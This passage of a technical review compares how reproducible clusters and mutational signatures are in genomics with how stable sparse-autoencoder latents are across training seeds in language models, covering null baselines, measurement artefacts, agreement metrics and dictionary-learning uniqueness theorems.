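In 2014, three researchers tested the method on simulated data with no clusters. They generated about 300 samples with 1,000 genes each. The samples varied along only two directions, in which they formed an evenly filled disc with no gaps or dense spots. The researchers then ran K-means 250 times on random 80% subsamples. The consensus matrices still showed clear blocks for K = 2, 3 and 4, and the clusters were even more stable at K = 7 or 8. When the samples filled a square instead, K = 4 was the most stable choice, apparently because each corner anchored one cluster.

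This agreement arises partly because the subsamples are not independent. Two random 80% subsamples share, on average, 80% of their members, so they share any accidental bump in the outline of the disc. K-means can use the same bump in every run, but a fresh set of samples would have its bumps elsewhere.

Another reason is the shape of the data, which fresh samples would share. Suppose the samples form one bell-shaped cloud with a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 1 in the other. With K = 2, the average squared distance to the nearest centre is 2.45 if the cloud is cut across its long direction and 4.36 if it is cut across its short one. The better cut is unique, so by the unique-minimum theorem K-means will find it in any large sample. Gene data are elongated like this because genes switch on and off together. Monti and colleagues' test data had independent features, which may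 be why the method passed.

The three researchers therefore built a null baseline with realistic correlations. They started with the activity of 1,740 genes in 202 glioblastomas, a type of brain tumour that an earlier project had divided into four subtypes by consensus clustering. Principal component analysis describes each tumour by its scores along a set of directions in which the genes vary together. The researchers kept the directions, replaced the scores with random draws from bell curves of the same width, and converted the results back into gene activities. The resulting 50 artificial data sets have the gene correlations of the real tumours but no groups. Consensus clustering of a representative one gave blocks at K = 4 as clear as those from the real data.

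Subtypes that aren't real can still appear to replicate in a second group of patients. A common way to confirm subtypes is to pick the genes that best distinguish them and check whether those genes form the same pattern in new patients. The researchers tested this method on artificial data sets that contained no subtypes. They divided one data set into four clusters, picked 551 such genes, and looked at the same genes in nine others. All nine showed the same four-part pattern, because the chosen genes were correlated with one another in the new data too.

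"Critical limitations of consensus clustering in class discovery" recommended simulating data with the same gene correlations but no clusters, and checking whether the real data are more stable. It also replaced the area score with the proportion of ambiguous clustering (PAC), the share of sample pairs whose consensus index (how often the two samples cluster together across runs) lies between 0.1 and 0.9. PAC measures disagreement between runs, but it still favours a large number of clusters, K. With many small clusters, most pairs are never together, and PAC counts those pairs as unambiguous.

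### Testing clusters against a null

*M3C* (John, Watson and colleagues, 2020) turned this recommendation into a significance test. For each K, its program calculates the PAC score of the real data and of many simulated data sets, each consisting of a single bell-shaped cloud with the same gene correlations as the real data. The p-value is the probability that such a cloud would look at least as stable as the real data. On a simulated data set without clusters, choosing K by PAC alone gave K = 10, the highest value tested, but none of the p-values was significant.

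They then reanalysed seven published data sets. The original researchers had used consensus clustering, hierarchical clustering (which merges the most similar samples step by step) or a consensus version of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes each sample as a sum of parts.

| Data set | Original method | Original K | K chosen by M3C | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma | consensus clustering | 4 | 4 | 0.00059 |
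| Diffuse glioma | consensus clustering | 4 | 8 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Pheochromocytoma | consensus clustering | 4 | 6 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ovarian cancer | NMF | 4 | 5 | 0.0078 |
| Lung cancer | NMF | 4 | 2 | 0.0018 |
| Breast cancer | NMF | 7 | 1 | 0.27 at best |
| Lupus | hierarchical clustering | 7 | 1 | 0.15 at best |

The four glioblastoma subtypes passed the test. This is better support than the clear blocks gave them, since structureless data can produce equally clear blocks. For breast cancer and lupus, where the original papers had reported seven groups, the test found no significant evidence of any. Groups may still exist, since a test can miss ones that are small or overlap. A significant result rules out a single bell-shaped cloud, but a curved or lopsided cloud without groups might also produce one.

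Stability is sometimes low, as it should be, when there are no clusters to find. *Omada*, which describes a clustering tool for gene activity data, tests the tool on simulated patients who all belong to one class. The average stability was 45% and the highest was 55%, below the 60% that the tool's developers ask for. Agreement across seeds can also fall when an algorithm looks for clusters that aren't there. *Benchmarking computational methods for single-cell chromatin data analysis* compared five seeds of the Leiden algorithm, which links similar cells in a network and looks for tightly linked groups. In simple data sets, forcing the algorithm to find too many clusters tended to make the seeds disagree more, as von Luxburg would expect from K-means. But without a baseline, a researcher who sees high stability can't tell whether the data are like Omada's or like the disc.

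In single-cell studies, researchers measure gene activity in individual cells and treat clusters as possible cell types. They often confirm a cluster by finding genes whose activity differs between it and its neighbour. But if they split a single population at the average activity of some gene, the halves will differ in that gene by about 1.6 standard deviations simply because of the split. Statisticians call it double dipping when the same data both define and confirm the clusters. *ClusterDE* corrects for this by also clustering artificial null data, then comparing how strongly each gene differs between clusters in the real and null data. Ramseier, Navia and colleagues address the same problem with artificial stand-ins for the data, known as knockoffs, in *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing*.

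Other methods test the clusters themselves. *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data* (2023) applied a significance test to atlases of the human lung and the mouse cerebellum and found several clusters that should not have been split. Sant, Mucke and Corces (2024), in *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data*, start with too many clusters and merge any two that a classifier separates no better than it does when their labels are shuffled. They compared CHOIR with 14 other methods on 25 simulated data sets that each contained one population. Only CHOIR and two others consistently kept the population as one cluster. Five of the methods could not, because they assume at least two clusters.

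Strict methods, however, can merge distinct populations. The other two methods that left single populations whole did so in some of the more complex simulations. In a real mixture of 190 cancer cell lines, CHOIR was the only one of six methods that kept them all apart, in a comparison run by its developers. Clusters can also be stable even when they combine distinct cell types. In *scICER*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found six stable clusters in one benchmark data set and ten in another, but some of them combined several types of T cell. When they clustered the merged groups again, the totals rose to seven and twelve.

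Even a cluster that survives a null test may not correspond to a cell type. Yu and colleagues also examined human pancreas cells that laboratories had measured with several sequencing technologies. Before correction, the cells grouped by technology instead of by type. The clustering algorithm did not create these groups, because the measurements really do differ between technologies. A comparison with a single structureless cloud could therefore correctly detect groups in the data, and clustering with a new seed could find them again.

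A stable cluster can be hard to interpret even when researchers have good records. *Immunoproteomic insights into inflammatory diseases of the critically endangered black rhinoceros* divides 80 blood samples into two stable consensus clusters of 44 and 36. The clusters were not significantly associated with subspecies, sex, age class or reported health. Their stability is compatible with an unrecorded biological difference, a difference in how people handled the samples, or a division of continuous variation into two groups.

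### Mutational signatures

Cancer genomics also uses a method closely related to the sparse autoencoder. Tumours accumulate mutations from several sources, such as tobacco smoke, ageing and faulty DNA repair, and each source tends to cause some types of mutation more than others. A mutational signature is the profile of mutation types for one source. *Mutational spectra and mutational signatures* explains that the usual profile has 96 entries, one for each combination of the six possible single-base changes and the four possible neighbouring bases on each side (6 × 4 × 4).

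Researchers see only the total for each tumour, so they have to infer the sources. They arrange the counts in a matrix V, with a row for each mutation type and a column for each tumour, and use NMF to approximate it as a product of two smaller matrices without negative numbers:

V ≈ WH

Each column of W is a signature, and each column of H lists how many mutations each signature contributes to one tumour. If 600 of a tumour's mutations come from a signature that produces a certain type 10% of the time, and 400 come from one that produces it 1% of the time, the model predicts 60 + 4 = 64 mutations of that type. W corresponds to an SAE's dictionary, though it usually has at most a few dozen signatures.

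NMF starts from random numbers and can end in different local optima, so researchers run it many times. In the standard procedure, they also resample the data before each run by drawing a new set of mutations for every tumour in proportion to its original counts. They then pool the signatures from all the runs and cluster them by cosine similarity. A signature that reappears in nearly every run forms a tight cluster, and researchers report the cluster's average as the final signature. They repeat this for different numbers of signatures and choose a number that gives signatures that are reproducible and reconstruct the original counts well. This test is stricter than retraining an SAE on identical data, because a signature has to reappear despite changes in the counts as well as in the seed.

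*Mutational spectra and mutational signatures* reports that the number of signatures found with this method grew from 22 in about 7,000 cancers to 30 in about 12,000. By 2025, researchers had described almost 200, at least 99 of them for single-base substitutions (SBS), according to *Investigating the origins of the mutational signatures in cancer*. Some have well-supported causes. SBS4, for example, probably comes from direct DNA damage by chemicals in tobacco smoke.

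### Recurring artefacts

The procedure also finds patterns that arise in the laboratory. *The repertoire of mutational signatures in human cancer* (Alexandrov, Kim and colleagues, 2020), whose signatures form the basis of the widely used COSMIC catalogue, marked some of them as possible artefacts. Later papers treat SBS27, SBS43, SBS45, SBS47, SBS51 and SBS60 as artefacts or potential artefacts.

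The chemistry of SBS45 is well understood. Breaking DNA into short fragments and preparing them for sequencing can oxidise guanine, one of the four bases, into 8-oxoguanine, which tends to pair with the wrong base when the DNA is copied. The sequencer then reports a change from C to A that did not occur in the patient. *The evolution of lung cancer and impact of subclonal selection in TRACERx* describes this as one of the most common artefacts of DNA preparation.

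*A Simple Model-Based Approach to Inferring and Visualizing Cancer Mutation Signatures* reports a signature of C-to-A changes in kidney cancer, lung cancer and melanoma. An earlier study had found what seems to be the same signature, called R2, in those three cancers and one other. The two studies used different statistical models, so they differed by much more than a random seed. But when the earlier team sequenced the DNA again or inspected the raw reads, they could not confirm most of the mutations behind R2. The pattern also largely matched the known effect of oxidation when laboratories break up DNA with sound waves. The newer study concluded that both signatures were probably artefacts.

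Comparing laboratories can also help identify artefacts. *BRCA locus-specific loss of heterozygosity in germline BRCA1 and BRCA2 carriers* analysed 1,186 breast and ovarian tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, and 80 from the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers excluded 60 TCGA tumours in which artefact signatures accounted for more than 30% of the total. At the same rate, about four of the Pennsylvania tumours would have exceeded 30%, but none exceeded even 10%. The two collections may differ in other ways, but a pattern that depends on who prepared the DNA is unlikely to come from the cancer.

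These artefacts are common in public data. *FIREVAT* examined nine groups of TCGA patients and found that the median combined weight of artefact signatures ranged from 6.6% in breast cancer to 68.6% in acute myeloid leukaemia. SBS43 appeared in several groups, so a researcher who took recurrence across cancers as a sign of a general biological process would have had good reason to look for its cause in the patients.

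A null comparison would not have helped with the oxidised DNA. Comparison with other structureless data reveals that the disc of simulated samples contained no groups, even though the runs agreed. In the oxidised DNA, the runs agreed because the sequencing files contain an excess of particular changes next to particular bases. That excess is real in the weakest of the three senses, and the signature describes it correctly; only the biological interpretation is wrong. More seeds, resampled counts and even a different model can't show where the excess came from, because they all start from the same sequencing files.

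Researchers therefore have to look at how the measurements were made. The TRACERx team sampled several regions of each tumour and fitted signatures separately to the mutations that all regions shared and to those found in only one. Damage during the preparation of one sample should appear only in that sample, while an early mutation in the tumour should appear in all of them. The team flagged any tumour or region in which an artefact signature had a weight of at least 0.2. Because artefact signatures recur, researchers who know the pattern can find and remove the false mutations.

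The most direct evidence that a signature has a biological cause comes from producing it on purpose. *Mutational signatures* (Koh, Zou and Nik-Zainal, 2020) reviews experiments that try to establish what causes the signatures found in tumours. In one approach, researchers expose human stem cells to a suspected cause of mutations, sequence them, and compare the resulting profile with the signature. Unexposed cells go through the same preparation as a control, because oxidation in the laboratory would affect them too.

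## Language-model dictionaries retrained with new seeds

Retraining an SAE with only the starting weights changed should be an easier test than the one mutational signatures have to pass, but many latents fail it.

### The same text with new starting weights

Paulo and Belrose ran this test on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. After 8 billion tokens of training, the two runs shared only 42% of their latents under the strict rule, which compares both encoder and decoder vectors. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each had a 30% overlap on Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested.

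Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would go unmatched in all eight. The observed share is much higher because the misses fall mostly on the same latents. The unmatched share shrank slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Nine runs are few for such an extrapolation, but Gerasimov and colleagues later found a similar split with 96 runs on GPT-2. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few lay in between.

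On Pythia-160M, the overlap between seeds fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or let more latents fire at once, and it rose when they trained for longer. It was lower in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle of the model.

Shared starting weights probably contributed to the good matches that another team reported between latents in neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. That team had used a public collection of SAEs, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed.

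To test whether the unshared latents were interpretable, Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent from 40 examples of text that activated it. The model then used the explanation to guess which of 200 new passages activated the latent. Half of the passages did, so random guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72. Latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One of these activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and activated on characters inside longer words. Another unshared latent, for words common in legal and formal language, scored 0.91.

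### Higher scores in later experiments

Song and colleagues used the same language model and reported a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens, using the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) after layer 8. They also asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the explanations of matched latents were. Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.58, 83% of the total, averaged 8.3, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. The ratings cover only 20 pairs in each similarity range, but they suggest that latents with similar decoder vectors usually respond to similar things.

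Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. As before, unstable latents have a match in at most 5% of other runs, and stable ones in at least 95%.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
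| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Letting more latents fire made TopK dictionaries less stable, as Paulo and Belrose had also found, but improved reconstruction. Good reconstruction does not require that much instability, though. JumpReLU dictionaries with 93 active latents explained as much variance as TopK dictionaries with 80, and had a third as many unstable latents.

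Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length of the TopK SAE with 64 active latents from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early on and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly.

### Why the figures differ

Much of the difference comes from the choice of measure. In the GPT-2 experiment with 64 active latents, the average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so two runs matched about 75% of their latents. Agreement in the same runs could be reported as 52% (stable latents), 75% (matches between two runs) or 90% (latents that are not unstable).

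PW-MCC is even harder to compare with a count, because it is an average. A score of 0.80 could mean that every latent has a match, or that 30% have none (if their best partners are at 0.45 and the other latents' are at 0.95). Raising the threshold also lowers the stable share and raises the unstable share. Gerasimov and colleagues found this for every type of SAE they tested, though the types' ranking stayed the same.

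Even fewer latents match across seeds if their encoder vectors must match as well. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained TopK SAEs on the even smaller Pythia-70M. Just under 10% of latents had a partner with a similar decoder vector, but fewer than 2% passed Paulo and Belrose's rule. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that decoder vectors alone don't determine whether two latents fire together. Even if the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly, two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never fire together, or have decoder vectors at right angles and always fire together.

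Dead latents, which never fire, complicate every measure. They receive little or no training signal, so training doesn't push their vectors to agree across seeds. If a third of a dictionary is dead and those latents contribute nothing to the average, the PW-MCC can't exceed 0.67 even if all the others agree perfectly. Leaving out dead latents raises measured agreement instead. When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights, the shared fraction of live latents rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the setting with 40 active latents, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore rose from fewer than 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than in the shared fraction. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would have learned largely the same latents.

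Dictionary size also affects stability, but not always in the same direction. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents in several models, the share of unstable latents rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2. The most extreme case involves transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict an MLP's output from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found only about 22,000 stable latents in a million-latent transcoder trained on Google's Gemma 3 4B. In most settings, more than half of the latents that recurred across seeds corresponded to single neurons of the original model.

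Some low scores reflect short training. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), 15% of the labelled TopK latents were stable after 50 million training tokens and 76% after a billion. Tuning can also raise a score. Song and colleagues tried six sparsity settings for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, so their 0.80 is what a tuned SAE can achieve rather than a typical score.

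### TopK or L1

These differences don't explain why researchers disagree about which kind of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. They suggest that the TopK rule may cause this because it is discontinuous. A tiny change in the weights can replace one latent in the top k with another, which may make it easier for runs to end in different local optima. Gerasimov and colleagues also found L1 far more stable, as did *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), in which TopK was the least consistent of three methods on the output of a language model's MLP.

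Song and colleagues found the reverse in both models they tested. Their comparison includes Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and also use an L1 penalty.

| SAE type | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

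The choice of measure can't account for this gap, so the dictionaries themselves must have differed. In the GPT-2 experiment, 81% of the L1 latents had a partner with a similarity of 0.7 or above in at least 95% of runs. Even if all other similarities were zero, the average would be at least 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.54, which is above the 0.47 that Song and colleagues report for Pythia-160M.

Dead latents are the most likely reason that L1 scored lower in Song and colleagues' tests. Song and colleagues note that their L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries for Pythia-160M contained more dead latents than the TopK and Gated ones, and PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, including dead latents. Gerasimov and colleagues added a term to the loss that gives dead latents something to learn. Tuning may also have played a part. On Pythia-160M, the best L1 penalty was the largest that Song and colleagues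 tried, and the best k for TopK was also at the edge of its range, so both methods might have done better with a wider search. Song and colleagues' proof that runs must agree under ideal conditions covers only TopK and doesn't imply that L1 does worse.

Most of the evidence suggests that L1 dictionaries are more stable across seeds than TopK dictionaries at similar sparsity, but they reconstruct activations less accurately. On GPT-2, L1 left 17% of the variance unexplained with 62 active latents, compared with 11% for TopK with 64. Some of L1's advantage in stability may come from failing to reconstruct the parts of the activations on which TopK runs disagree. To establish whether L1 is more stable, researchers would have to train both kinds on the same model, treat dead latents the same way, and compare them at equal reconstruction as well as equal sparsity.

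### Rare latents and frequent ones

The experiments agree better on which latents recur. Song and colleagues grouped the matched latents of two TopK runs on Pythia-160M by how often they fire:

| Firings per million tokens | Number of latents | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

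One plausible reason is that rare latents get little training. At these rates, a latent in the lowest group would fire between 50 and 1,200 times in 500 million tokens, while one in the highest group would fire at least 13 million times. Song and colleagues also argue from synthetic data that a dictionary with limited capacity uses most of it for common features.

Gerasimov and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-2, where stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Paulo and Belrose report a less regular pattern. The latents that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other runs, and those that fired least had none, but a significant number of unshared latents fired more often than the average fully shared one. Differences in how the papers measure frequency may explain part of this discrepancy. Song and colleagues plot the lower of the two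 frequencies in each pair, so a latent with an unrelated partner can look rare just because the partner is. This makes the link between rarity and disagreement look stronger. Paulo and Belrose avoid this problem by using the frequency in one fixed run.

Firing frequency also leaves much of the variation in recurrence unexplained. The similarities in the lowest-frequency group have a standard deviation of 0.28, so some very rare latents recur almost exactly. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* combines six measurements from a single run to predict whether a latent will reappear, which works much better than using firing frequency alone.

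### The score of a random dictionary

An average similarity means little unless one knows what two unrelated dictionaries would score. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.036 for d = 768. But matching picks the best of m candidates, and the largest of m such cosines is roughly

√(2 ln(m) / d)

For m = 32,768 and d = 768, this is √(20.8 / 768), or about 0.16, which is slightly high; the true average is closer to 0.15. Doubling the dictionary size raises the result only to 0.17. The number of dimensions matters much more, and reducing it from 768 to 128 would raise the result to 0.40.

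A PW-MCC of 0.80 is therefore far above chance. Counts of matches need almost no correction for chance, because a similarity of 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations above the average for a random pair. However, the similarity of 0.10 between the Supreme Court latent and its assigned partner is no higher than expected by chance.

Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, however. If the decoder vectors of both runs lay in the same 100 of the 768 dimensions but were otherwise random, their best matches would average about 0.4. Two runs could therefore score well above the random baseline of 0.16 just by using the same subspace, without agreeing on any direction within it.

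The baseline is most useful during training. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives a more exact version of it, which came within 0.03% of the scores of actual random dictionaries. Liu then trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but by then dictionaries from different seeds agreed no more than random ones. For TopK SAEs, agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random level. On Pythia-410M, dictionaries of very different sizes all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level with enough training, so stopping too early may cause some of the instability of large dictionaries.

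*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML 2026, confirms that reconstruction is a poor guide to when training is finished. With limited computing power, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity of decoder vectors across seeds was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training made the decoder vectors more similar, but the latents' firing patterns and effects agreed more slowly.

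Restarting dead latents during training, as researchers sometimes do, can also make agreement misleadingly high. When Liu did this, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below that of runs without restarts. Liu attributes the jump to the training procedure, not to anything the SAEs had learned. Someone who compared the runs only at epoch 10 would have mistaken the jump for excellent stability, and checking against the random baseline would not have revealed the mistake.

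### What low agreement justifies

Low agreement across seeds is good evidence for Paulo and Belrose's view that a dictionary is not a complete list of a model's features. One of their runs contained a latent that fires on Supreme Court citations, and another had no close counterpart. An auditor who searches a dictionary for such a latent and finds none therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent these citations. Likewise, a missing deception latent doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of deception.

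A latent's failure to recur across seeds is much weaker evidence that the latent is spurious. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* takes a stricter view: "For a feature to be considered 'real', it should reoccur between seeds." By that standard, the Supreme Court latent isn't real, even though its explanation is good at predicting when it fires. A good explanation doesn't prove that the model uses a latent either, since SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also earn high explanation scores. More runs add less evidence than their number suggests. If a latent is hard to learn because its pattern is rare, that rarity can cause all eight misses, so they aren't eight independent signs that the latent is spurious.

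Unshared latents can also be among the most important. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied five models whose activations vary far more in some directions than in others. SAEs trained with different seeds shared 47–63% of all latents but only 5–11% of the 50 most important ones. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 did not recur. Many of these latents point partly along the single direction in which the activations vary most. Every run covers that direction, but with a different set of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents in GPT-2 contribute little to reconstruction. However, they tested this by removing random samples from a group of about 1,600, and such samples can easily miss a few dozen important latents. Discarding every latent without a match could therefore remove much of the SAE's description of the strongest variation in the model's activations.

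## Synthetic data where the true features are known

The true features of Pythia-160M are unknown, so researchers can't check whether the Supreme Court latent is one of them. With synthetic data, the true features are known, so researchers can measure both how closely latents match them (recovery) and how closely latents match across runs (agreement). Part of the relation between recovery and agreement follows from geometry alone.

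### Accuracy, shared error and agreement

Let t be a true feature, and let u₁ and u₂ be the decoder vectors that two runs learn for it, all of length one. If both latents have a cosine of c with t, each is the sum of a part along t and an error at right angles to t:

u₁ = c t + √(1 − c²) e₁

u₂ = c t + √(1 − c²) e₂

The unit vectors e₁ and e₂ are the directions of the two errors, and r is the cosine between them. If the runs err in unrelated directions, r is close to 0. If they make the same mistake, r is 1. Multiplying out gives the agreement between the two latents, since the terms that combine t with an error vanish:

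u₁ · u₂ = c² + (1 − c²)r

Two latents with c = 0.9 and r = 0 therefore agree at 0.81. Two much worse latents with c = 0.5, which point 60 degrees away from the true feature, also agree at 0.81 if r is about 0.75. Someone who sees only the agreement can't tell these cases apart. The same formula can be written as

1 − agreement = (1 − c²)(1 − r)

The right-hand side is zero both when the latents have no error and when they all have the same error. Agreement therefore measures how much the runs differ from each other and does not measure any error they share.

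The difference matters to anyone who averages over runs, as cancer researchers do with mutational signatures. The average of ten latents with c = 0.9 and r = 0 has a cosine of 0.99 with the true feature, because unrelated errors mostly cancel. The average of ten latents with c = 0.5 and r = 0.75 reaches only 0.55.

Two latents that each have a cosine of at least 0.922 with the same true feature must match each other at the usual threshold of 0.7. The cosine r can't be lower than −1, so the agreement can't be lower than c² − (1 − c²) = 2c² − 1, which is at least 0.7 when c is at least √0.85, or about 0.922. In terms of angles, two vectors within 23 degrees of t are within 46 degrees of each other.

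A failed match therefore shows that at least one run missed that accuracy, but not which one. The unmatched latent may be a perfect copy of a true feature that the other run never learned. On GPT-2, about 75% of latents matched between two of Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK dictionaries with 64 active latents. If GPT-2 has true features, at most about 75% of the latents in one run can be within 23 degrees of a true feature and have a counterpart in the other run that is also within 23 degrees of it.

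Two latents can agree perfectly even if they have nothing to do with a true feature, because the formula reduces to r when c = 0. A successful match therefore doesn't show that the latents have recovered a true feature.

### When only one dictionary fits

As with K-means, perfectly optimised runs must agree if only one solution fits the data. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) worked out when this happens for data that consist of exact sparse sums. Their theorem relies on the spark condition. A list of feature strengths is k-sparse if at most k of its entries differ from zero. A dictionary D meets the condition if two different k-sparse lists f and f′ never produce the same activation:

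Df = Df′ only if f = f′

Two k-sparse lists differ in at most 2k entries, so the condition holds exactly when, among any 2k directions in the dictionary, none is a weighted sum of the others. The horizontal, vertical and diagonal latents of the earlier toy example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), meet it for k = 1 because no two lie on the same line. They fail it for k = 2 because the diagonal latent equals 0.6 times the horizontal one plus 0.8 times the vertical one.

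The theorem is easiest to see for k = 1. Every activation then lies on one of several lines through the origin, one for each feature. Another dictionary that reconstructs each activation with a single latent needs a latent on every line. If it has as many latents as lines, it has exactly one on each, so it can differ from the original only in the order, length and sign of its vectors.

Suppose k = 2 and there are three features, pointing in independent directions in three-dimensional space. Each pair of features spans a plane, so all the activations lie on three planes. A researcher collects six activations from each plane, no two of them on the same line through the origin. A rival dictionary with three latents also has only three pairs, so at least two of the six activations from each plane must be combinations of the same pair. Those two activations determine the plane, so this pair of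 latents spans the same plane as the true pair. The rival dictionary therefore has the same three planes, which cross in the same three lines, and each line contains one true feature and one of its latents.

For larger k, the proof compares k-dimensional subspaces and intersects them step by step until only lines remain. With m features, it uses k × C(m, k)² activations, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of m. In the example with three planes, this is 2 × 3² = 18.

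Song and colleagues apply the theorem to two TopK SAEs trained on the same data, treating each dictionary as an alternative to the other. The theorem assumes exact sparsity, which TopK SAEs guarantee. Both SAEs must also reconstruct the data with almost no error, and the data must include enough varied combinations of features for the counting argument to work. Song and colleagues also show that the spark condition holds if decoding any k-sparse list and encoding the result always returns the original list. In that case, no two lists can produce the same activation, because the encoder would have to return both lists for the same input.

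These assumptions are far from met in language models. The GPT-2 dictionaries with 32 active latents left 14% of the variance unexplained. With 16,384 latents, the number of possible sets of 32 has 100 digits, so no data set can contain them all. Song and colleagues accept that nobody can verify this assumption on real activations, and they treat high agreement there as evidence of consistency, not a guarantee.

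The solution may still be unique when the assumptions fail, since they are sufficient but not necessary. Hillar and Sommer note that experiments often succeed with less data than their bounds require. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) proves a version that tolerates noise. If another dictionary of the right size reconstructs every activation to within a small enough error ε, its directions differ from the true ones by at most a constant times ε. This version also requires far fewer combinations of features. With 16 features and k = 3, 16 well-chosen combinations out of the 560 possible are enough.

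Their theorem also covers dictionaries that are slightly too large, but the guarantee weakens quickly. In the example with 16 features, one extra latent reduces the number of features the rival dictionary must contain from 16 to 14, and two extra latents reduce it to 12. When k is greater than 1, the theorem guarantees nothing for a dictionary with twice as many latents as true features.

The theorem shows that any two exact sparse descriptions of the data are the same. Recovering the true dictionary requires extra assumptions about how the data arose, as Song and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. If the data arose from a sparse sum of true features, the true dictionary gives an exact sparse description, so a learned dictionary that fits must equal it. If the data arose in some other way, there is no true dictionary to recover. The runs may still agree, because the loss may have a single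 best solution, as it can for K-means with too few clusters.

The theorem also does not cover training. Hillar and Sommer leave open whether a learning algorithm will reach the unique solution, and only experiments can show whether SAEs do.

### Dictionaries of the right and wrong size

Song and colleagues first tested a case close to the theorem's conditions. They chose 16 random directions in eight dimensions as the true features and generated 50,000 activations, each a sum of three of these features with random strengths. They then trained SAEs with 16 latents from five seeds. For this case, Hillar and Sommer's main theorem requires 940,800 specially constructed activations, but their version for random draws requires only 44,800 to guarantee uniqueness with 95% probability.

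TopK SAEs with the correct k reached a recovery (GT-MCC) of 0.97. Recovery for standard SAEs with an L1 penalty rose to 0.72 during training and then fell to 0.63. For both types, agreement between runs (PW-MCC) followed recovery throughout training and ended at a similar value. This is the main evidence for using agreement in place of recovery.

The evidence is weaker at the lower end, because even random directions score high when there are only eight dimensions. A dictionary of 16 random directions would score about 0.6 against the true features, so the standard SAE's 0.63 is hardly better than chance. Two random dictionaries would also score about 0.6 against each other, because the true features are themselves 16 random directions. Agreement and recovery must therefore be equal both at chance level and when every run is perfect. In the experiment, they also stayed close between those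 two extremes.

Song and colleagues then gave TopK SAEs more or fewer latents than there are true features, with eight features active at a time:

| Dictionary | True features | Latents | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right size | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | similar |
| Too large | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
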